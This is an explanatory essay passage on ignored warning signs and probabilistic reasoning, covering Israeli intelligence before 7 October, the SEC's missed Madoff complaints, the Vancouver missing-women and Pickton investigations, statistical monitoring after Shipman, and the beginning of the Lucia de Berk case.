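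A more detailed, roughly 40-page version reached Military Intelligence in spring 2022. In it, rocket fire would send soldiers into their bunkers, and drones would disable the cameras and automated guns along the border. Fighters would cross at 60 points by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot to overrun the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which guarded that border. Hamas followed the plan closely on 7 October 2023.

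The Gaza Division wrote its own assessment in 2022. Its analysts recognised that Hamas had planned a raid of unprecedented scope, but the division called the plan a "compass", meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but had not got there. Most senior officers who discussed the plan also saw it as a framework for building up forces. That November, a Southern Command document of roughly 60 pages had one page on the possibility of a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid" although the plan described an invasion.

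The military's intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure was never considering that Hamas might try a mass invasion. That is true of Southern Command's scenarios, which did not include an attack on this scale. But the 2016 memorandum described such an attack, and so did the Gaza Division's analysts. Both treated it as so unlikely that it changed very little about the defence of the border.

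### V.'s argument

On 6 July 2023, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told other intelligence experts about a day-long Hamas exercise. Dozens of commandos had practised shooting down aircraft, seizing a kibbutz and taking a military training base, where they were to kill all the cadets. They had used the same line from the Quran that opened the "Jericho Wall" plan. The analyst, called V. in Israeli reports, argued that the exercise matched the plan and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out.

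A colonel in the Gaza Division praised the analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and recommended waiting patiently. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* attributes nearly the same phrase to the division's intelligence officer, a lieutenant colonel. When V. noticed unusual activity and wrote again in late September, he told her that a raid was unlikely and put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, which ended the day before the attack.

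Unlike the ten analysts in the hypothetical company, V. put the plan, the exercise and the intercepted talk of killing villagers together and drew a conclusion from all of them. Some colleagues agreed with her, but the officers who received her conclusion still thought such an attack was fanciful.

But V.'s argument was about capability. She did not say that war was imminent, or dispute the general view that Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, did not want one. Evidence of capability alone should have mattered a great deal. It could have served the same purpose as the outside tester's break-in to the company's network. If an officer had put the chance that Hamas could carry out the plan at 1 in 20, and the chance that it would choose to within a year, if it could, also at 1 in 20, then proof of capability would have raised the probability of an attack that year from 1 in 400 to 1 in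 20, even if nobody had changed their opinion of Sinwar.

The exercise was also some evidence about Hamas's intentions. A group that only wants to govern has less reason to spend years revising an invasion plan, and to risk exposure by rehearsing it, than a group that intends to carry it out. The size of that difference is debatable, because a deterred enemy may also train to keep its fighters busy or to gain leverage in negotiations. But an officer who had already decided that Hamas did not want war could treat every exercise as training for its own sake, and so learn nothing about its intentions.

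The Gaza Division's intelligence officer disputes the account that he ignored the warning. The military released him from service in 2026, and he petitioned the High Court to be allowed to stay. According to Ganot (2026), in *ההנחיה" שנתן לנגדת ו' ותחושתו ל"סיכול ממוקד*, he told the court that he had been the first to notice that Israel had stopped collecting intelligence to test what Hamas could do, and that V. put the point in writing at his direction. He said this in his own defence, but if true, it would help explain why the low estimate of Hamas's capability lasted so long, since an agency that believes an enemy doesn't want to attack will put less effort into finding out whether it could.

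### Who had which sign

Lappin, in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, reports on a review of the military's investigations led by the retired general Sami Turgeman. In November 2025 it listed a "lack of engagement" with "Jericho Wall" among six main causes of the disaster. The chief of staff then appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine how the military had handled the plan. Evidence given to Numa's panel, together with earlier findings, shows how unevenly knowledge of the signs had spread:

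| Sign | Who had it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 version of the plan | Israeli intelligence; reportedly also Prime Minister Netanyahu | Some senior officers who reviewed the later version |
| 2022 version of the plan | Military Intelligence, the Gaza Division, the Operations Directorate | Herzi Halevi, chief of staff from January 2023; Shlomi Binder, head of the Operations Division |
| V.'s warnings | Other intelligence experts, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer | The head of Military Intelligence, at least until early October 2023 |
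| Unusual activity on the last night | Military Intelligence | Binder, until 2:30 a.m. |

Halevi says he learned of the plan only in late October 2023, after the war had begun, which is odd because he had earlier commanded both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports the findings about Binder.

The failure to connect the 2018 and 2022 versions of the plan probably did the most harm. An officer who saw only one version could reasonably call it an aspiration, but the later version was much more operational, and comparing the two showed that Hamas was making progress. Even V. did not connect the 2022 plan with its predecessors at first, and the military's investigators thought that experts with longer service might have. Sources familiar with the Numa panel's discussions say that if commanders had known how long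 Hamas had been developing the plan, Southern Command might have asked for more troops and got them.

On the night before the attack, several of the women soldiers who watched the border raised alerts, according to Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said*. There were signs that Hamas's leaders were meeting. Israeli SIM cards, which the attackers would use to communicate after crossing the border, became active inside Gaza. Fox News reports that nobody raised an alarm over the cards because the same thing had happened before.

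Israel learned during the war, from captured documents and interrogations, that Hamas had come close to invading three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. If Hamas had also activated SIM cards during one of those preparations, the precedent that reassured the analysts on duty was an attack that Hamas had called off. The analysts could not have known this, but they knew only that no attack had followed, not that the earlier activation was harmless.

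### Fifty years after the "conception"

In October 1973, Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the surprise attack, called this belief the "conception". Bar (2025) recalls in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* that Israeli analysts took the enemy's movements for an exercise. American intelligence accepted their judgement and passed it back to them, so it appeared to be an independent second opinion.

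In 1973 the Israelis, like the CIA's analysts, were right about Egypt's aircraft but wrong about its intention. In 2023 Israel misjudged both Hamas's capability and its intention. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, considers the later failure worse in important respects, because Israel's leaders in 1973 held urgent discussions about a possible attack in the last days before the war. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told him that many people in Military Intelligence gave warnings in 1973 that its chief ignored, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong.

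Israeli Military Intelligence had trained its analysts on the 1973 war for half a century, and V. cited the war in her July emails, warning that "history may repeat itself if we are not careful". After the war, the intelligence agencies set up a devil's advocate system to argue against prevailing assessments, but by 2023 the military's version was a small department with almost no power. In the last weeks before the attack, the military also formed "red teams" to question whether Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation.

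The 1973 war makes it fairly easy to see that a fixed belief about an enemy is dangerous, but recognising one's own is much harder because a belief with years of supporting evidence looks like knowledge. A red team needs either different evidence or different people, and the teams of September 2023 could not have known about the three near-invasions. The military's investigators harshly criticised groupthink but did not expect a bigger devil's advocate department to reduce it much. They put more weight on hiring people with broader training and keeping them longer. The new intelligence chief is nevertheless expanding the department to the size of a brigade.

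Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reported Numa's first public remarks in July, and they also point to a loss of expertise. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," he said. He was shocked to find that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture.

### In defence of the officers

The officers who dismissed the plan had better reasons than the outcome suggests. All armies write plans they never use, and Hamas trained often. The officers also had some reason to think that an attack would be against Hamas's interests. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who developed the plan, thought so too. He opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the head of the military wing, overruled him, and he then lost his post.

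Earlier alarms had also come to nothing. V. had been warning of an invasion since 2022, and Military Intelligence itself warned of danger in April 2023. When Hamas did not attack, the military wrote off the April warning as a waste of resources. An alarm that passes without an attack should lower the estimated probability of one, but not by much if attackers often postpone. Suppose that an enemy planning an attack holds off during three alarms in four. Each alarm that passes without an attack then multiplies the odds that the enemy is planning one by three quarters. After three such alarms, a 50% chance would fall only to about 30%.

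The signs are easier to read now that everyone knows what they meant. Israel also did not know the date of the attack, and no analyst could have predicted from the July exercise that it would come on the morning of 7 October. Only a few people in Hamas knew the exact time of the attack. Some senior commanders learned of it several hours beforehand, and the foot soldiers a couple of hours before.

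That defence explains the failure to predict the day much better than it explains why only a few companies were on duty at the border. Officials conceded privately to the New York Times that if the military had taken V.'s warnings seriously and sent large reinforcements south, it could have blunted the attack and perhaps prevented it. Permanent reinforcements would have been expensive, and other fronts needed troops. But the case for them did not depend on knowing the date of an attack or what Sinwar wanted. Aviv Kohavi, who was chief of staff until January 2023, thought of deterrence as temporary and called Sinwar unpredictable in his summary of the 2021 fighting. On that view, it was safer to decide how many soldiers to station there based on what Hamas could do than on what Sinwar seemed to want.

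## Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

The Israeli officers who read Hamas's plan had no quick way to check whether Hamas would carry it out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had an easier problem with Bernard Madoff. Several people told the SEC which crime they suspected, and the SEC could probably have exposed it with one letter to the right organisation.

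Madoff ran a well-known trading firm in New York and quietly managed money for investors. In December 2008 he confessed that the money-management business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit. The operator doesn't have to invest anything as long as new deposits keep up with withdrawals. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's Inspector General told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992. Its staff had made three examinations and two investigations related to the business but had never checked Madoff's trading with an independent third party.

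### More options than existed

Madoff called his strategy a "split-strike conversion". He claimed to buy a basket of shares in 30 to 35 large American companies that tracked the S&P 100 index. He also claimed to sell call options on the index, which gives up any gains above a certain level, and to buy put options, which pay out if the index falls below a certain level. A real portfolio of this kind loses less than the market in bad months and gains less in good ones.

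Harry Markopolos, who had worked with similar strategies at another investment firm, did not believe Madoff's results. In his notes for a meeting with SEC staff, in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), he wrote that Madoff reported losses in three of 87 months, while the market fell in 26. In August 1998, when the S&P 500 fell 14.58%, Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%.

Markopolos's best argument needed little more than public figures. A description of the strategy stated that the options would match the value of the shares, so Madoff needed about as many dollars' worth of calls, and of puts, as he had invested. On 2 May 2000, there were 102,745 call contracts outstanding on the Chicago exchange. Each covered 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75:

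102,745 × 100 × 776.75 = about $8.0 billion

The puts came to about $9.5 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff had between $3 billion and $7 billion in the strategy, and perhaps more. At $3 billion, Madoff would have sold more than a third of all the calls outstanding, and at $7 billion nearly nine-tenths. By March 2001, Markopolos was hearing that the total was more than $12 billion, or one and a half times the value of the calls outstanding on that day in May.

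Madoff could in theory have traded options privately with banks instead. According to Varma, a finance professor, Markopolos pointed out in his 2005 submission that private trades on this scale would exceed banks' limits on exposure to one counterparty. He also asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with the banks' trading staff.

### What the SEC received

Kotz counted Markopolos's three submissions as versions of one complaint.

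| Date | Sender | Allegation | Who received it and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Unnamed | An unregistered firm, Avellino & Bienes, offered "100%" safe investments with steady, high returns | SEC staff suspected a Ponzi scheme and found that Madoff handled all the investments, but concentrated on Avellino & Bienes |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Markopolos | Madoff's strategy could not produce his returns; by 2005, a Ponzi scheme was "highly likely" | Boston office; no examination after the first two, and a New York enforcement investigation after the third |
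| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could duplicate the returns or find the options trades | Washington examiners, who started an examination but never finished it |
| April 2004 | Staff of an investment firm, in internal e-mails | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading | New York examiners, who found the e-mails during another examination, then examined Madoff in 2005 and closed the case with questions open |
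| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million | Madoff might be running a sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale" | No separate examination or investigation |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a rich client's money with his firm's; the second letter added that he kept two sets of records | The second letter went to the SEC Chairman's office; no separate examination or investigation |

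Markopolos forwarded Kotz an earlier e-mail, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (2009), in which he wrote that the SEC's Boston office had sent each of his submissions to the New York office. Two magazine articles in 2001 also questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady.

Markopolos, the hedge fund manager and the writers of the internal e-mails each made a strong argument that Madoff's trading could not be real, whereas each of the ten log entries in the hypothetical company was weak evidence. The SEC could have caught Madoff by following up any one of these arguments.

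### Looking for front-running

The examiners looked instead for front-running, in which a broker who has received a large customer order trades ahead of it to profit when the order moves the price. Madoff's trading firm handled many customer orders, so he could have traded ahead of them to benefit his investors. This theory could explain his steady returns without requiring anyone to believe that he had invented the trades.

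The hedge fund manager's 2003 complaint did not explicitly mention front-running. That December, the SEC's enforcement division passed on a separate tip that did, and the Washington examiners planned their work around it. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that the group chose front-running because that was its expertise. An SEC manager then phoned the hedge fund and discussed whether Madoff was carrying out the strategy at all, but the group did not change its plan. The New York examiners had e-mails explaining why the options trading must be false, but they also concentrated on front-running, along with "cherry-picking", or assigning profitable trades to favoured accounts. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's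 Failure* (2010), Senator Dodd said that supervisors had told their offices to look only for frauds they understood.

Front-running was a reasonable suspicion. Markopolos had raised it himself, although he calculated that knowing about orders up to 15 minutes ahead was worth only 3 to 12 cents on a $46 share. The mistake was to test only for front-running. Because front-running requires real trades, an examiner looking for it checks when Madoff traded and tends to assume that the trades took place.

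On 2 June 2005, a New York examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running his customers. This should have made a Ponzi scheme seem more likely, just as a clean test of the logging system made an intruder seem more likely in the company. Suppose an examiner had initially given front-running a 70% probability, honest skill 25% and a Ponzi scheme 5%. Ruling out front-running would raise the probability of a Ponzi scheme to 17%, even before counting the evidence about options. Instead, the New York examiner suggested, without any analysis, that Madoff was "extremely well connected to European order flow information". The supervisor later admitted that the team never found out how Madoff made those returns.

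The examination team had also dropped the question about options, because Madoff told them he had stopped using options after January 2004. Yet the team had obtained trade confirmations from his firm that showed index options trades in 2005.

In the enforcement investigation that followed Markopolos's third submission, staff also drifted to other offences. They spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own investors. Madoff had to register in 2006, but the SEC did not examine him as an adviser afterwards.

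### Two examinations at once

The Washington examination started more than six months after the hedge fund manager complained. Supervisors then moved the team to an urgent review of mutual funds, and the team never went back to Madoff. It had not entered the examination in the SEC's tracking system, which its group regularly neglected to use. The New York office took eight months to start its own examination, partly because managers were waiting for an examiner who understood options.

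Neither office knew about the other's work until May 2005, when Madoff told the New York examiners that he had already given the information they wanted to Washington. Washington sent its papers on 9 June, a week after the New York examiner had dismissed front-running. The papers contained no findings and no list of open questions.

Sharing the complaints earlier would have helped, though less than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest. Markopolos, the hedge fund manager and the writers of the e-mails all relied partly on the same public figures for options, so their arguments were not independent. Still, their agreement made it unlikely that one of them had simply miscalculated.

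### Asking someone other than Madoff

The decisive test was to ask an independent organisation whether Madoff's trades existed. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the shares that American brokers hold. After Madoff's confession, Kotz's consultants compared DTC's records for 26 January 2005 with the confirmations Madoff had sent to one client, the fund Fairfield Sentry. According to the confirmations, Fairfield alone held 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies, but DTC's records showed 90,200 for Madoff's whole firm.

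SEC staff came close to making this check several times:

- In 1992 they did look at a DTC statement, but they got it from Madoff. The examiner Vasilakis recorded that the firm's stock record "exactly matched" it.
- In December 2003 the Washington team drafted a letter requesting trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry regulator. They never sent it, on the grounds that reviewing the data would take too long.
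- In May 2005 Barclays told New York that Madoff's account there had no recent transactions, and mentioned that he also dealt with an affiliate of the bank. An assistant director saw no need to follow this up, and the examiners said they never saw the reply.
- During the enforcement investigation, the NASD reported that Madoff had held no options positions on a date that staff had asked about. They took no further steps, and decided not to send a letter they had drafted to his supposed European trading partners.

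Madoff also gave the enforcement staff his DTC account number. Benefits Canada reports that he was convinced in 2006 that they had caught him and was "astonished" when they overlooked the evidence.

The Washington letter would have been useful even for testing the team's preferred theory, front-running. To establish front-running, the examiners needed independent records of when Madoff traded. Those records would have exposed the Ponzi scheme by showing that most of the trades were missing.

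A mismatch at DTC would not have been quite conclusive. Madoff claimed to trade in Europe before the American markets opened, and American records would omit those trades. He also claimed that on some days he had moved a client's whole portfolio into Treasury bills, which foreign institutions could have held. But few people traded American shares in Europe at those hours. A gap of nearly 400 to 1 would have given the SEC good reason to write to European regulators, since even a small chance of a fraud this large justified asking.

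### Standing, inexperience and distrust

The SEC's staff knew that Ponzi schemes happened, since they had suspected Avellino & Bienes of running one, but they doubted that Madoff would run one. Madoff did not fit the staff's "profile" of a Ponzi operator, according to Posner in *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*. The alleged size also made the fraud harder to believe. Markopolos told the Corporate Crime Reporter that perhaps five hedge funds in the world had as much as $2 billion in 2001, when he was alleging that Madoff had $12 billion to $20 billion.

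Madoff's standing therefore made fraud seem less likely. This was partly reasonable, because a man with a successful legitimate business has less need to steal. But both examination teams found that the secretive money-management business earned much more than the famous trading firm, and neither treated this as concerning. His standing also affected how they weighed his answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized* reports that staff accepted his explanation in May 2006 that he had a perfect "gut feel" for the market.

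The low prior also contributed to the distrust of Markopolos, since enforcement staff expressed disbelief in his 2005 complaint almost immediately. But he had also given them reasons to be wary by asking about a reward in earlier notes and offering to go undercover with a new identity and a disguise. A careful investigator might discount such a person's stories about Madoff, but the number of options in Chicago was the same whoever reported it. Besides, the Washington examiners thought the hedge fund manager highly credible and still did not test his allegations.

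Inexperience is a separate cause. Simona Suh, an attorney on the enforcement investigation, told the SEC Office of Inspector General that she had never worked on a Ponzi case. Someone who does not understand options markets may give the missing options a likelihood ratio near 1, even with an open mind about Madoff. Several private firms, which had no power to demand his records, saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Their decision was easier because they needed only to doubt him, but it shows that the evidence was clear to people who knew the business.

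Missing records and poor communication were also problems, separate from a low prior. The examination staff had no formal procedure for handling tips, and some members of the Washington team said they had never seen the complaint that led to their examination. Markopolos told New Hampshire Public Radio (2010) that the Boston and New York offices got along badly. Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work.

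The 1992 case is the best evidence that disbelief was not the only problem. The staff suspected the right crime but the wrong firm. They made sure that Avellino & Bienes's customers were repaid, and apparently did not consider that Madoff might have taken the money for this from other clients. In 2004, the Washington examination focused on front-running, probably more because of the examiners' expertise and the enforcement tip than because of disbelief.

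Because SEC examiners thought it unlikely that Madoff's trades were fake, minor obstacles also seemed decisive. The Washington team thought the trading data would take too long to review, and a New York supervisor told examiners not to contact the funds that invested with Madoff, apparently for fear of a lawsuit if they withdrew their money. Neither objection would have mattered much to someone who thought the trades might be imaginary. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, so examinations that had never properly tested the suspicion became a reason to dismiss it, as had happened with the German navy's reviews of Enigma.

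### How the SEC changed its handling of tips

In February 2009 the SEC commissioned a review of how it handled tips, and in August it announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect, assess and track the hundreds of thousands it received each year. It also trained examiners to investigate Ponzi schemes. Kotz's office made 37 recommendations for examinations, and the examination division agreed to all of them. If staff had not assessed a tip within 30 days, they would have to explain why to the division's director. If a tip merited an examination but had not led to one within 60 days, they would have to tell the director. They would also have to log every examination and, whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud, check a sample of trades or balances with independent third parties.

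In September 2009 the review of tip-handling was still unfinished, so no results yet showed whether the changes worked. Kotz's office recommended testing the new procedures every year. Faster handling would have shortened the delays of six and eight months but not stopped the examiners from looking for the wrong offence. The compulsory outside check is more promising because examiners must make it even if they think the allegation is absurd. The SEC could test this by giving examiners disguised versions of the Madoff complaints and counting how many ask an outside organisation for the records.

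## Deaths with one cause and deaths without: Vancouver, Shipman and de Berk

Everyone who complained to the SEC about Madoff already had a suspect, but police facing a series of killings often have none and may not know that the killings are connected. Egger (1984), in *Working Definition of Serial Murder and the Reduction of Linkage Blindness*, named the failure to connect crimes by one offender "linkage blindness". He argued that serial murder was as common as it was in the United States partly because police forces shared almost no information about unsolved killings. About 4,200 murders a year, a fifth of the total, had no known motive, and an unknown number of these were serial killings.

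The FBI set up a national database of violent crimes in 1985 to deal with this problem, and Canadian police later built one too. Such databases work only if officers describe crimes consistently. *Computerized Crime Linkage Systems* (Bennell, Snook and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which 237 officers read a two-page account of a murder or a sexual assault and filled in the Canadian form. Of the details that at least one officer in a pair marked as present, the pair agreed on 38% for the murder and 25% for the sexual assault. In a second test, ten officers worked from a full case file, and their agreement about weapons was 2%. Both tests were somewhat artificial, so agreement in real cases could be higher or lower. But if officers describe the same crime this differently, a database will often miss the resemblance between two crimes by the same person.

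Nor does a database help much when investigators have already made the connection and their superiors reject it, as happened in Vancouver.

### Vancouver's missing women

In the mid-1990s, women who sold sex in the Downtown Eastside, a very poor part of Vancouver, began to disappear more often. Detective Constable Lori Shenher, whose job was to find them, told a public meeting in February 1999 that 30 were missing. Six had vanished between 1978 and 1992, and eleven in 1998. Robert Pickton, a pig farmer in nearby Coquitlam, was murdering many of them. Police arrested him in February 2002, and prosecutors eventually charged him with killing 26 women.

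Two long reviews followed. *Missing Women Investigation Review* (LePard, 2010) examined the work of the Vancouver police, where LePard was deputy chief constable. *Forsaken*, published in December 2012, was the report of the Missing Women Commission of Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Wally Oppal.

Some officers suspected a serial killer early. In August 1998 Shenher wrote that the cases "are related and should be treated as such". The next month Kim Rossmo, a detective inspector who specialised in the geography of serial crime, planned a working group to find out whether a serial murderer was at work. Inspector Biddlecombe of the Major Crime Section objected strongly, and the group broke up after two meetings. LePard attributes this partly to personal conflicts and partly to a wish to keep the investigation within the section. The Commission found the rejection hard to understand, because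 Rossmo had only asked the police to investigate the possibility of a serial killer, without claiming that there was one.

In February 1999 Biddlecombe suggested that the police would find the women given enough time. This was a sensible objection, because any list of missing people contains too many recent names. Police have had longer to trace the people who vanished earlier, so the list can show a sharp rise in the latest year even if people are disappearing at the same rate as before.

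Rossmo tested the objection by working out how long missing people usually stay missing. Police found 90% of them within two weeks and 99% within 22 weeks. Most of the women had been gone for much longer than that, so he predicted that only two of the 28 then on the list would turn up.

These percentages alone do not show that anybody had killed the women. The Vancouver police received about 3,000 missing-person reports a year, so even if they found 99% of people within 22 weeks, about 30 a year would still be missing. But that does not explain why so many were women from one neighbourhood, with no similar rise among the men who lived there.

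In May 1999 Rossmo concluded that the increase was statistically significant and that the most likely explanation was a serial killer. If the women had been killed, he thought, several separate killers were unlikely, because nobody had found a body. If each killer had a one-in-two chance of hiding a victim for good, twenty separate killers would all succeed only about once in a million times, whereas one killer with a good method of disposal could easily account for all twenty victims.

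Senior officers drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of bodies. The Commission repeatedly heard the phrase "no body, no crime", and several managers believed that a murder investigation could not begin without physical evidence. The lack of bodies did count against murder, since most murders leave a body, but it also counted against overdoses, one of the other explanations under discussion, for the same reason.

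The main rival explanation was that the women had moved away. This also had some basis, since some women in the sex trade had worked a circuit that included Alberta and Washington State. In 1997 a First Nations group had given the police a list of women it believed were missing or murdered. The list grew to 71 names, and Constable Dave Dickson accounted for all but two of them within weeks. Managers expected the women now missing to be accounted for too. LePard thought the managers should have paid more attention to the fact that Dickson had found the earlier women easily, while a far more thorough search could not find these.

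Dickson no longer expected to find them. In November 1998 he reported that most of the missing women had stopped collecting their welfare cheques and that their families had heard nothing. Several had been on methadone programmes that required them to collect a dose every day, which would have made it hard to travel. Police traced four women on the list during 1999, three of them alive. That was more than Rossmo had predicted, but 27 women were still missing in February 2000.

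The managers knew that serial killers existed. In the early 1990s, a police project had looked into 25 killings between Vancouver and Victoria as the possible work of a serial killer. Of the victims, 23 were women in the sex trade. Police also believed that one unidentified man had murdered three women with ties to the Downtown Eastside in 1995. The managers should therefore have considered a serial killer fairly likely from the start. Their mistake was to wait for a body, because a killer who was good at hiding bodies would leave none for police to find.

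Six women who fitted the pattern vanished in 1999, but nobody reported them missing until 2000 or 2001. Because of the delay, the disappearances seemed to stop in 1999, and the case lost urgency.

### Pickton and a misleading DNA test

By the end of 1999 the police had strong evidence against Pickton. He had nearly killed a woman from the Downtown Eastside with a knife at his farm in 1997, though prosecutors halted the case in January 1998. One informant told police in 1998 that a friend of Pickton's had seen women's identification and bloody clothing in his trailer. In 1999 three people reported that Lynn Ellingsen had described watching him butcher a victim in his barn. Ellingsen denied telling the story. The provincial homicide investigators who interviewed her believed her, although LePard considers her denials "utterly lacking in credibility".

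The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who policed Coquitlam, were in charge of investigating Pickton. They promoted their lead investigator to another post that August, and the investigation petered out. LePard blames the RCMP's failure, more than the Vancouver managers' doubts, for how long Pickton remained free.

Many investigators also wrongly thought that whoever had killed the three women in 1995 had probably killed the missing women too. They had that man's DNA, and in November 2000 they found that it did not match Pickton's. The RCMP made no further entries in Pickton's file. The joint task force that took over in 2001 still thought the two series were probably connected, so it was less interested in him.

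The more likely it was that the same man had committed the 1995 murders and killed the missing women, the more the mismatch counted against Pickton. If an investigator had put the chance that Pickton killed the missing women at 30%, and the chance that one man killed both groups at 70%, the mismatch should have reduced the chance that it was Pickton to about 11%. If the chance that one man killed both groups was only 20%, the mismatch should have reduced it only to about 26%. Both groups of victims had ties to the Downtown Eastside, but that would also be true if two different men had looked for women there.

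The task force was not targeting Pickton when the case broke. In February 2002 a junior RCMP officer got a warrant to search the farm for an illegal gun, and the search turned up an identity document and an inhaler belonging to two of the missing women.

### Disbelief or prejudice?

LePard denies that the police had an institutional bias against sex workers. He concedes that there would have been more alarm if as many women with more conventional lives had disappeared, but attributes this to the unpredictability of sex workers' lives. He also argues that the force had a very good record of investigating known attacks on them. The Commission was more critical, seeing "an aspect of victim blaming" in how the police assessed the risk and saying that much of society had treated the women as "nobodies". HuffPost (2012) reported that Oppal blamed public indifference as well as poor police work.

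Prejudice can produce the same inaction as disbelief, but in different ways. The decision to act depends on the stakes as well as the probability, as with the Pearl Harbor alert, so officers who care less about the victims will wait for a higher probability before they act, even if they estimate it correctly. Prejudice can also lead them to accept a poor explanation, such as that women with children and daily medical appointments had all wandered off.

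If LePard is right about the force's record, its officers were not simply indifferent to violence against sex workers. But a force can work hard on a known attack and still fail to recognise an unknown one because of a stereotype. LePard rejects a shortage of staff as the root cause, and says the force could have set up a murder task force if its managers had accepted the serial killer theory.

### Shipman and the running total

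Pickton hid his victims' bodies, whereas Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, signed his victims' death certificates. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and judged another 45 probable. Most were older women. Each death had an ordinary explanation, such as an 81-year-old's bad chest in a cold January, and nobody added the deaths up. When Richard Baker did so in 2001, he found that since the 1970s Shipman had signed about 224 more certificates for patients over 64 than expected from other local doctors' figures. The inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group.

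Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a running count would have raised an alarm. The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses as the data come in. For a doctor, these might be that patients die at the expected rate and that they die at twice that rate. The test has four steps:

1. For each period, estimate how many deaths to expect, given the patients' ages and other risks.
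2. Count the actual deaths, calculate the likelihood ratio of the doubled rate to the expected rate, and take its natural logarithm.
3. Add the result to the running total.
4. Signal if the total reaches an upper threshold. If it falls to a lower threshold, stop and accept the expected rate. Otherwise, wait for the next period.

If deaths occur independently, the logarithm in step 2 is easy to calculate:

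log likelihood ratio = (actual deaths × 0.693) − expected deaths

Adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, as with the ten log entries in the hypothetical company. The table shows an imaginary doctor whose patients are expected to have ten deaths a year.

| Year | Deaths | Log likelihood ratio | Running total | Running total, never below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
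| 1 | 12 | −1.68 | −1.68 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.09 | −0.59 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 19 | 3.17 | 2.58 | 4.26 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.78 | 4.36 | 6.04 |

With an upper threshold of 3, the test signals in the fourth year. A total of 3 means that the deaths so far are about 20 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the expected rate. A doctor whose patients die at the expected rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that total.

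The last column shows a common variation, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, which resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. This stops a doctor's good early years from offsetting later deaths, and here the alarm comes a year sooner. But even an ordinary doctor will cross the threshold if the monitoring goes on for long enough.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have flagged Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison used to set the expected number of deaths. The earlier date is 13 years before his arrest, though he had killed about 64 people by then, and the later date is only a year before it. The choice of what counted as normal therefore mattered far more than the details of the test.

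Both dates are also theoretical, because nobody had death rates for individual family doctors at the time. Researchers at Imperial College London later tried to reconstruct these rates but found usable data only from 1993 onwards. Doctors and officials may have found it hard to believe that a colleague was a murderer, but even those open to the idea would have had no figures to check.

### The other eleven doctors

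The Imperial researchers applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other eleven had a large share of patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would trigger about 320 alarms, nearly all for innocent people. Even after adjustment for patients' ages, death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, and the records contained little about how ill the patients had been.

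Murder remains unlikely even after a signal because its prior probability is so low. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report commissioned by the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) put the odds that any given medical professional is murdering patients at around one in millions. If the odds start at 1 to 2 million, a signal at a threshold of 3 raises them to about 1 to 100,000. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore saw such charts as a screening tool, to be followed by cautious inquiries into the reasons for each signal.

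Other doctors had noticed how many of Shipman's patients were dying, and the police investigated in 1998 but found too little evidence to charge him. They built a case only after learning that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour. They then found that he had given lethal doses to healthy people and changed their medical records to make them look ill. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000.

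### One in 342 million

In the Netherlands, hospital managers and investigators concluded that Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse in The Hague, was a serial killer, when there had probably been no murders. Her colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality when a child in her care suddenly died. The hospital announced that the death was completely unexpected, and officials searched her past shifts for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. Judges acquitted her after a retrial in 2010.

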